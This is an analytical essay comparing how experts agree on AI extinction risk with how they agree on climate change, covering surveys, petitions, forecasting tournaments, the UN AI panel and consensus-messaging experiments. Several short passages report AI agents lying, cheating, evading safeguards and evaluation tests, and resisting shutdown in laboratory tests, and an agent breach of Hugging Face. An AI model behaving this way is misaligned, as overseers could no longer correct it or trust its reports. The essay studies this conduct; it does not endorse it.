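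Selection could also explain the pattern, as it could in the climate polls, where agreement rose with expertise. People who are already afraid of AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. In an experiment within his survey, Field randomly gave respondents one of four short passages to read and asked for their views before and after. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly moved, whichever passage people read. If sceptics were unconvinced only because they hadn't come across the arguments, the warnings should have had more effect, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test and only 87 people got that far.

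It also isn't obvious which respondents count as the specialists. The safety researchers knew more about instrumental convergence but less about some of the mathematics of machine learning. Someone who thinks future AI will resemble today's software will trust the engineers, while someone who expects it to behave more like a new species will trust the safety researchers. Field found that respondents tended to divide in a similar way, between those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

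### Inside and outside the companies

Interviews let researchers explain their views at greater length than a survey can. In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers what would happen if AI could do AI research and so speed up its own development. The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

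They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive. One explanation is that company staff see unreleased systems and know how much work those systems already do. Another is that people who expected explosive progress were keener to join these companies, and now have careers and shares that depend on it. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. If that happens, outsiders will find it even harder to check what insiders tell them.

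The interviewees were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that AI developers must not cross, but almost all favoured measures to make the companies more transparent. Because the interviews covered only 25 people, chosen for their prominence, agreement by 20 of them does not show that 80 per cent of the field agrees. The interviews are better evidence of which disagreements exist than of how common each view is.

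They also show a weakness in the UCL sample. If people at the leading companies think differently from academics, we can learn little about their views from a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents work in research institutions. Industry is not a single group either. UCL's respondents in firms were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI and to name hype as their main concern. Many of them presumably worked at ordinary firms that use AI, not at the laboratories where researchers discuss automating their own jobs.

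### Statements and petitions

Petitions lack a denominator, because their organisers don't record how many people saw the text and declined to sign.

The Oregon Petition is the best-known example from climate policy. In 1998 a small private institute in Oregon began collecting signatures against the Kyoto Protocol. Signatories declared that there was no convincing evidence that human greenhouse gas emissions would cause catastrophic heating. Frederick Seitz, the physicist who had accused Benjamin Santer of corrupting the IPCC's review process, wrote the covering letter. The organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 American signatures, about 9,000 of them from people with doctorates.

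Anyone with a science degree could sign the petition, including engineers and doctors, and only 39 of the signatories listed climatology as their field. More than ten million Americans probably qualified, so roughly 0.3 per cent of them signed. The other 99.7 per cent didn't necessarily disagree, since most had surely never heard of the petition. Pranksters got the name of a Spice Girl onto an early version of the list. Journalists took a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related subjects and could identify 26 of them. Of those 26, 11 still agreed with the petition and 6 said they would no longer sign.

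The signed statements on AI come from people with much more relevant knowledge. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures showed that people inside the field also took the risk seriously. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50 per cent, and the list doesn't show how many AI researchers would have refused.

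In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace such work deliberately. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing down, but some may well oppose using it now, so it would be wrong to add their names to the November survey's majority for slowing or stopping.

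The researchers' published comments show that the wording allows for different views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that a bad version of the policy could make things worse. Laura Weidinger made a conditional case, supposing that AI will change the world as much as electricity did.

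The statement had 1,171 signatures at the end of July and 1,386 by mid-September. This increase does not show that support had grown. The 1,386 signatories would be about 14 per cent of the staff if the companies employed 10,000 people between them, and 3.5 per cent if they employed 40,000. The rest might disagree with the statement, or they might not have read it.

Employees who sign a call for limits on their own company's work show more conviction than those who answer an anonymous survey, because their employer can see their signatures. This argument is weaker than usual here, since Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. Their staff had less to fear from joining them, and a few may have felt that they ought to. A private poll of a random sample of employees would avoid this problem and also show how many of them disagree.

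## How the evidence behind AI risk estimates compares with climate science

Signatures and survey answers show what researchers believe, but not their evidence for it. Climate scientists who attribute recent warming to humans can cite physics that anyone can check and decades of measurements that fit it. AI researchers who give human extinction a 5 per cent chance have far less evidence to cite, and most of it concerns what AI can do rather than whether AI will kill everyone.

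### What climate scientists share

The Earth's surface gives off heat as infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of it, as John Tyndall showed in the laboratory in 1859. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. That estimate now looks too high, but not wildly so.

The modern calculation starts with the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the Earth retains when the concentration rises from C₀ to C:

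extra heat = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Doubling the concentration gives 3.7 watts. A planet that warms by one degree radiates about 3.2 watts more, so it has to warm by 3.7 / 3.2, or about 1.2 degrees, to restore the balance. Feedbacks then add to this. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which equals

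1.2 / (1 − f)

The total warming is 1.5 degrees when f is 0.2 and about 4.4 degrees when f is 0.73. A US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney gave almost the same limits in 1979. One group of modellers had estimated about 2 degrees and another about 4, and the panel extended that range by half a degree at each end. This method was rough, but the panel also looked for overlooked effects that could reduce the warming to almost nothing and found none. It did this before temperature records showed a clear trend.

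Measurements have since shown carbon dioxide and temperature rising. When Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, the air contained about 315 parts per million, up from about 280 before industrialisation. It now contains more than 420, and the mix of carbon isotopes has shifted in the way burning fossil fuels would shift it. In the 2010s the world was about 1.1 degrees warmer than in the late nineteenth century.

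The pattern of the warming helps to identify its cause. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom. Extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, as Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967, and balloons and satellites have since recorded both changes. (Ozone loss accounts for some of the cooling in the lower stratosphere, but not for most of it higher up.)

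Climate models also have a track record. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it. Some of the others had the physics about right but relied on wrong assumptions about future emissions. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 warmed about 50 per cent too fast, largely because it assumed more methane and CFCs than the world produced. When Hausfather's team compared how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra heat, 14 of the 17 matched observations.

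A mistake in the satellite record wouldn't affect the isotope evidence, and neither depends on the laboratory physics. Boaz Miller wanted this kind of varied evidence behind an agreement before treating it as a sign of knowledge.

### The case against extinction probabilities

The best-known attack on AI extinction forecasts is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The two Princeton computer scientists object to governments acting on such forecasts, but not to people making them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which it can't give if the forecaster can't explain the number.

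Insurers can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. None of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, some forecasters have estimated how much computing human-level intelligence needs by comparing machines with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind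 this comparison far less well supported than those about asteroids. The comparison also doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgment, and the judgments vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38 per cent.

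Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not show whether to believe their estimate of AI risk. If someone who had called several elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, people would not believe it. They also argue that a habit of overrating rare events is practically impossible to detect. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of ranking the first forecaster higher under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

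The trillion is misleading, because they have the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in scores is luck. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. Let e be the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will give, and suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gap between the two scores is then e³/3 per question, with a variance of about e⁴/3. For a 95 per cent chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, the number of questions has to be about

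2.7 × (e⁴/3) / (e³/3)² = 8.1 / e²

With e at 0.01, that is about 81,000 questions. The two differ only on the 1 per cent that concern long shots, so roughly 800 long-shot questions would be enough. That is a lot of work, but possible. The example of the election forecaster and the aliens raises a better objection, since a record on 800 unlikely floods and coups still wouldn't show much about AI.

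Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible principle for governing, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is.

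Their preference among forecasters has also aged badly. They advised anyone who trusted the tournament's numbers at all to go with the superforecasters, who have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. (Progress isn't extinction, so this doesn't make the experts' 3 per cent right.)

### Deciding without a good number

A government still has to decide something. Suppose a safety measure costs C and would remove a fraction r of the chance, p, of a disaster that would cost L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worth having if

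p > C / (r × L)

A measure that costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the chance of a $100 trillion disaster, roughly a year of the world's output, is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 per cent. A minister who rejects the measure is acting as if the chance is lower than that, or as if the measure wouldn't work, even if no one writes a number down. The median AI expert's estimate in the tournament would be above this threshold and the median superforecaster's below it. If the measure cost $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.01 per cent and both estimates would be above it. Rough probabilities can therefore settle some decisions but not others.

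If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, the threshold in the same formula falls to zero, and any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice. This worries Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They also doubt that officials interpret these numbers as intended. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent.

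They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work out well if the risk turns out to be high. This objection seems right. It removes the presumption in favour of carrying on as before, though it doesn't make the probability estimates any more reliable.

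Another option is to ask experts for more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a die that has three hidden faces. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, but as many as four in six could have one, because the hidden faces might all have stars. If you were asked for a single probability, you might say one in three, based on the visible faces, and your answer wouldn't show that you hadn't seen half the die.

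Lohn proposes that experts divide 100 per cent between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. A single estimate of "25 per cent" could mean 25 per cent for, 75 per cent against and no ignorance, or 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against and 99.6 per cent ignorance, since the evidence splits one to three in both cases. A minister would want to know which of these an expert meant. The experts on climate tipping points did something similar when they gave upper and lower bounds. However, the share assigned to ignorance is also a guess, and the minister still has to decide what to do about that ignorance.

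### Speculation that turns out to be right

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, is much more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but in *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is more sympathetic to their essay than most people who share her worries are. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Strict rules about evidence make both institutions slow, but they let people with different hunches and interests reach agreement. She thinks relaxing the rules would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than sensible AI regulation.

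She therefore accepts that arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but she doesn't think this makes them foolish. Arrhenius was speculating in 1896, and by her reckoning it took about eighty years for anything like a scientific consensus to form. She thinks a similar delay for AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed". As an example of AI changing faster than researchers can study it, she cites a METR trial which found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from later that year, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

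Arrhenius's calculation is a flattering example because most other speculations from 1896 have been forgotten. Someone at the time who couldn't tell his calculation from a crank's would have been reasonable to wait for more evidence. Cotra's argument about the danger of waiting is stronger. If AI might become uncontrollable within a few years, a method that takes decades is no use, even if it always reaches the right answer.

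Cotra is more hopeful than this suggests. Researchers once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or let them run unsupervised on the internet. Now they can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards. Cotra doesn't expect evidence as solid as that for greenhouse warming, but she thinks consensus could be "dragged along at the speed of AI". Scientists could then agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, though whether they do depends on which question they are trying to settle.

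### Which AI claims could have a 97 per cent

| Claim | Main evidence | Could a climate-style consensus study cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI agents sometimes cheat or break their instructions | Repeatable tests of existing models | Yes |
| AI will soon complete projects that take a person a month | Trends in test results | The trend so far, but not its future |
| AI will cause human extinction | Arguments, plus tests that bear on some of the steps | No, though a poll could record opinion |

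Researchers can measure how existing models behave. Lohn cites evidence that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time, but adds that experts may not know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond. Other researchers can run tests like these on the same models, so a pollster could sensibly ask whether the tests establish that some current models deceive people or break their instructions. The statement would need careful wording, because "AI agents cheat" doesn't specify which agents, how often or in what conditions.

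AI models may also recognise these tests and behave differently, a problem physicists don't face when they measure how much infrared carbon dioxide absorbs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, lists this among the reasons AI is hard to evaluate. Researchers could therefore agree that models keep up a deception in 85 per cent of tests without agreeing that the rate would be the same in real use.

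Forecasts of AI capability also start from measurements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research which found that the length of software task leading systems can complete, measured in human working time, doubled every four to seven months. Going from one working day to twenty would take 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the faster pace and 30 at the slower. Such projections are useful for planning, but nobody has a theory of why the doubling should continue at a steady pace, whereas climate modellers can explain what happens to the heat that greenhouse gases trap. An economist who projects next year's growth from the last five years is in much the same position as the AI forecaster.

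Measurements of today's AI systems don't extend to human extinction. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far, if anyone could draw one, would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But the trend would describe current technology, and people are worried about technology that doesn't exist yet.

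A pollster could still get near-unanimous agreement by weakening the proposition. For example, almost every AI researcher might accept that nobody can rule out extinction. Andrew Montford complained that the consensus in the climate count was too shallow to settle much. The same complaint would apply to this result, which, unlike the climate count, would have no stronger polls to support it.

### Months of argument, little movement

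If people share good evidence, their opinions should move closer together. The 2022 tournament tested this fairly directly. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in particular risks. They worked in teams for several months, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. According to the organisers' report, as quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, "few minds were changed".

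The Forecasting Research Institute tried again the next year with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Answering even the best short-term question they found would be expected to close only a small part of the gap.

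The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at about 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how soon such an outcome might happen.

Stubbornness may explain some of the failure to converge. Both exercises also took place before AI agents were doing much in the world, and the participants had already heard most of the arguments. But climate researchers were presumably no less stubborn, and outsiders still moved towards the specialists' view as the measurements came in. The continued disagreement over AI is decent evidence that the two sides were relying more on general outlooks than on facts they could show each other, but it isn't evidence that either side's estimate is wrong.

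Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers between rounds. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimate was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, which fell to 12 per cent if people took pragmatic precautions.

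An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is about the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. American regulators typically value a life saved at around $13 million, which would make a million deaths 130 times as bad as the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. Their 21.5 per cent covers a much broader set of outcomes than the tournament's 3 per cent for extinction, so the difference doesn't show that experts have grown seven times as worried.

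A reader also can't add the risks up, because the same disaster could count under several headings. Treating 18 risks of 10 per cent each as independent would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall figure, since they didn't ask for one.

The experts agreed more about who was exposed to the risks and who should act on them. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if more than 60 per cent of experts chose the median answer and at least 90 per cent came within one point of it. By that test, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible for addressing most of the risks. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for the chance of catastrophe, and report that the experts diverged sharply on it. The experts also disagreed about priorities. Each could name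 three top concerns, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by 26.8 per cent of experts, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if they had picked at random.

After three rounds of feedback, the experts agreed about responsibility, which is largely a moral judgment, but still disagreed widely about how likely disaster is.

### Whose field is extinction?

For the cause of recent warming, the relevant experts are fairly easy to find, because people publish research on exactly that. Hardly anyone has an equivalent qualification for extinction by AI. An argument that AI will kill everyone might run through four steps:

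1. People build machines that can outdo them at nearly everything.
2. Some of those machines pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People fail to notice or to stop them.
4. The result is the death of everyone, and not some lesser disaster.

Machine-learning researchers know most about the first step and safety researchers about the second. The third depends on how companies, armies and governments behave under pressure. A specialist in epidemics or food supply may know more about the fourth than either kind of AI researcher.

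Splitting the question up also shows how people can end up so far apart. Someone who gives each step a 71 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 25 per cent overall. Someone who gives each step 18 per cent arrives at about 0.1 per cent. Those are the starting positions of the two groups of 11, a gap that Lohn describes as 250-fold, and at no single step does either person have to be certain of anything. (The real argument has other routes to disaster, so four steps is a simplification.)

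Whoever runs a study chooses the experts and so influences the result. To qualify for the Delphi study, people needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria make sense for comparing 24 risks, but they favour people whose careers focus on the dangers of AI. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part. Saeri and colleagues concede that participants may have been more concerned than experts in general.

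Superforecasters have the opposite weakness. They are good at weighing scattered evidence and have no stake in AI, but they may not know the technology well enough to notice when it is changing. Averaging the two groups' estimates wouldn't fix this, because their errors have different causes and nobody knows how large they are. It would make more sense to ask each group only about the step it understands, as several climate studies did with ice and emissions. This would still leave a large gap at the third step, where nobody has much of a record.

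### What the AI assessment bodies agree on

AI now has two international bodies that somewhat resemble the IPCC. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. No government had to approve it line by line, so none has committed itself to what it says.

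The report gathers evidence about what AI can do, what harm it has done and how well safeguards work. It makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes a wide range of expert opinion about the likelihood of loss of control but gives no probability of its own.

The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. A disclaimer describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members agree that capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them, that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They say they can't yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including AI's effects on jobs and how far it raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, and they give no probability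 of extinction.

Unlike the IPCC, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't label each finding with a level of confidence, so readers have to work out for themselves that a sentence about laboratory tests has better support than one about AI eventually outsmarting people. The General Assembly also excluded military uses from the panel's mandate, so the panel can't consider some of the routes to catastrophe that worry people most.

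When they launched the report, its two chairs went further than the findings that 40 people had signed. Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and Maria Ressa said that the risks to "our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026). Even a sceptic could accept Bengio's statement, since it claims only that there is no guarantee, while Ressa's is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

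In September the panel assessed the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring. The panel's default explanation for the breach was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. An incident like this leaves more room for interpretation than a thermometer reading, which is a reason to doubt that more incidents will quickly bring more agreement.

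The UN AI panel's standing with governments is still unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel has to be independent enough for scientists to trust it and close enough to politics for governments to use it. The IPCC took years to achieve both.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that many people produce evidence about AI and a few bodies summarise it, but nobody has the job of getting researchers to agree on what it means. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, would give that job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He wrote the paper before the UN panel existed. He thinks the summits where governments discuss AI are too political. One American vice-president stressed threats to humanity at one summit, and another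 said at a different summit that he hadn't come to talk about safety.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to borrow from the IPCC by reaching agreement through discussion rather than votes, using standard terms for uncertainty and recording dissent. Recording dissent matters a great deal because an organisation asked to produce consensus will be under some pressure to do so, and the geneticists of 1956 showed that a united front can hide disagreement. AI companies also help pay for NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could deal with that, but this may be optimistic when the subject is how to regulate those companies.

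Researchers at NeurIPS would be well suited to establishing how often AI agents cheat and whether a given safeguard works. They could check each other's tests, and a poll of them afterwards would be informative. They have no special knowledge of how a government would respond to an AI system that had escaped, so a poll of 16,000 machine-learning researchers on that subject would add little to a poll of 16,000 other well-informed people.

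## Experiments on telling people what experts agree on

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agrees, in order to change their beliefs or their support for a policy. Psychologists have tested it for more than a decade, mostly with the 97 per cent figure for climate change. People who hear the figure readily revise their beliefs about what scientists think, but their own views on what to do hardly change.

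### A chain of small effects

In 2014 only 12 per cent of Americans put agreement among climate scientists at 90 per cent or more. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), based on a 2014 experiment, proposed the gateway belief model, in which correcting this underestimate sets off a chain of further changes.

1. A person reads that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.
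2. The person's perceived consensus rises.
3. The person becomes more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are responsible, and worries about it more.
4. As a result, the person wants more action on climate change.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message is supposed to work only by changing how much people think experts agree. Frank Luntz relied on much the same theory when he advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty.

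The 1,104 Americans in the experiment answered questions about climate change in the middle of a survey on other subjects. Most of them then saw one of ten versions of the 97 per cent message, while a control group read entertainment news. Everyone then answered the climate questions again. The message raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

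All answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. For the later steps, the team estimated how much each answer tended to change with a one-point change in the answer before it. Multiplying these estimates along each route gives the extra support for action associated with one extra point of perceived consensus.

| Route to support for action | Calculation | Extra support |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.12 × 0.08 | 0.010 |
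| Belief that humans are responsible | 0.15 × 0.08 | 0.012 |
| Worry | 0.07 × 0.19 | 0.013 |
| Either belief, and then worry | 0.12 × 0.07 × 0.19 + 0.15 × 0.13 × 0.19 | 0.005 |

Together, the routes imply that support for action rises by 0.040 points for each point of perceived consensus. A message that raises perceived consensus by 12.8 points should therefore raise support by about half a point out of 100, which is a very small effect. The paper nevertheless calls its findings the strongest evidence to date that public understanding of the consensus is "consequential".

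### Kahan's objections

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs, reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). The original paper's table of before-and-after answers had mostly combined the control group with the people who saw the message. When Kahan separated them, support for action had risen only 2.1 points more among people who saw the message than among the control group, who saw entertainment news. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11), as could the difference in belief that climate change is happening. The effects on worry and on belief that humans are responsible were statistically significant but tiny.

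He also objected that only the first step of the model, from the message to perceived consensus, compared randomly assigned groups. The later steps are correlations across all participants, including those who never saw the message. People who raised their estimate of the consensus also tended to want more action, but that doesn't show that one change caused the other.

Kahan is right about the model, but his reanalysis is weaker evidence that the message does nothing, because the control group had only about 100 people. His figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.5 to +4.7 points for the effect on support. The experiment was much too small to detect the half-point effect that the model implies, and it couldn't rule out one several times larger.

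Kahan's broader objection is that accepting the consensus can threaten a person's identity. Someone whose friends all see climate policy as an attack on their way of life may lose those friends by changing sides, and gains almost nothing by being right, since one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. Such people have a good reason to explain away the 97 per cent figure, so the message might fail to persuade them or even backfire. Kahan has also questioned whether laboratory effects would last in ordinary life, where people hear competing messages and have a side to defend.

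Some experiments supported him. John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a consensus message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views. Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov found that reading a consensus message immediately strengthened people's belief that humans cause climate change, but didn't increase their support for climate policies. The effect on belief was gone six months later.

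### The replication

The model's proponents, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, answered with a much larger experiment in *The gateway belief model* (2019). Half of its 6,301 American participants saw the message. Kahan had already complained that anyone can make a trivial difference statistically significant by inflating the sample. That's true, but measuring a small effect accurately also requires a large sample, and readers can then decide whether the effect is big enough to matter.

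Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points among people who saw the message and by 0.6 points in the control group. This time every other measure also rose significantly. Support for action went up by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 7 with the message and by 0.03 without it.

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that a small effect on support was to be expected. The message is about climate science and doesn't mention policy, so its effect should shrink at each step, and earlier studies may have been too small to detect what was left. They defend the theory reasonably, but in doing so they concede Kahan's practical point. The small rise in support also isn't quite a rise in support for policy, because the question was only whether "people should be doing more or less", with no measure or cost specified.

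The replication counts against Kahan's argument about identity. Conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, partly because they started lower (62 per cent against 76). The team suggests that people find it less threatening to change their minds about what scientists think than to change their own position. That may be true, but it also limits what the message can achieve. The increases in conservatives' own beliefs, worry and support for action weren't reliably larger than those among liberals.

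The two camps disagree partly about what counts as success for a consensus message, and both cite the same experiment by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman. Kahan stresses that the message had no effect on support for climate policies and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues stress that the results fitted the gateway model and that the message worked about equally well across the political spectrum.

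The replication shows that the message raised both worry and support for action. It doesn't show that the worry raised the support, because the team could randomly assign who saw the message but not who worried.

### Results from many countries

Most of this research had used American participants. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the message on a much more varied group of 10,527 people. It reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

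The two studies' published figures aren't directly comparable. The 2019 team divided its results by the spread in how much people changed their answers, which is smaller than the spread in the answers themselves. The middle column below shows those results recalculated with the wider spread.

| Outcome | US, 2019, as published | US, 2019, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
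| Belief that it is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are responsible | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On this basis, the results of the two experiments are close for everything except perceived consensus. An effect of 0.47 would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 68 per cent of it, compared with about 51 per cent for an effect of 0.02.

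Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message has no direct effect on support for action. Van der Linden's co-authorship makes this result more convincing, because he had good reason to hope for a different one. The researchers found no backfire. The message corrected perceived consensus most among people who hadn't heard it before, and at least as well among people on the right as on the left.

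The participants weren't typical of their countries. About 68 per cent had a university degree, and their average guess of the level of expert agreement was already about 85 per cent before they saw the message. The message might have a larger effect on a less informed group, which would have more to learn.

Pooled results look similar. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments. In one, covering 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, perceived consensus rose by a little over half a standard deviation and people's own beliefs by about a tenth of one. The other found that various messages, including ones about consensus, had no effect on support for public action.

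*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found significant effects all the way to support for action. These findings conflict with the other results less than they seem to, because a sample that large can show that an effect is above zero even if it is tiny. Nearly half of the participants may also have come from the 2019 replication, in which case the new analysis isn't a very independent check.

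The biggest effect is also open to some doubt. In the 2015 study, nearly a third of the people who saw the message answered "97" when asked again, so they may have been repeating a number they had just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint by defenders of the method, replies that perceived consensus improves even if every answer near 97 is attributed to memory. People who answered exactly 97 also reported being more persuaded than others and changed their own beliefs slightly more, which is decent evidence that they weren't just repeating the number. Asking them again a few weeks later would be a better test.

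### Planting trees

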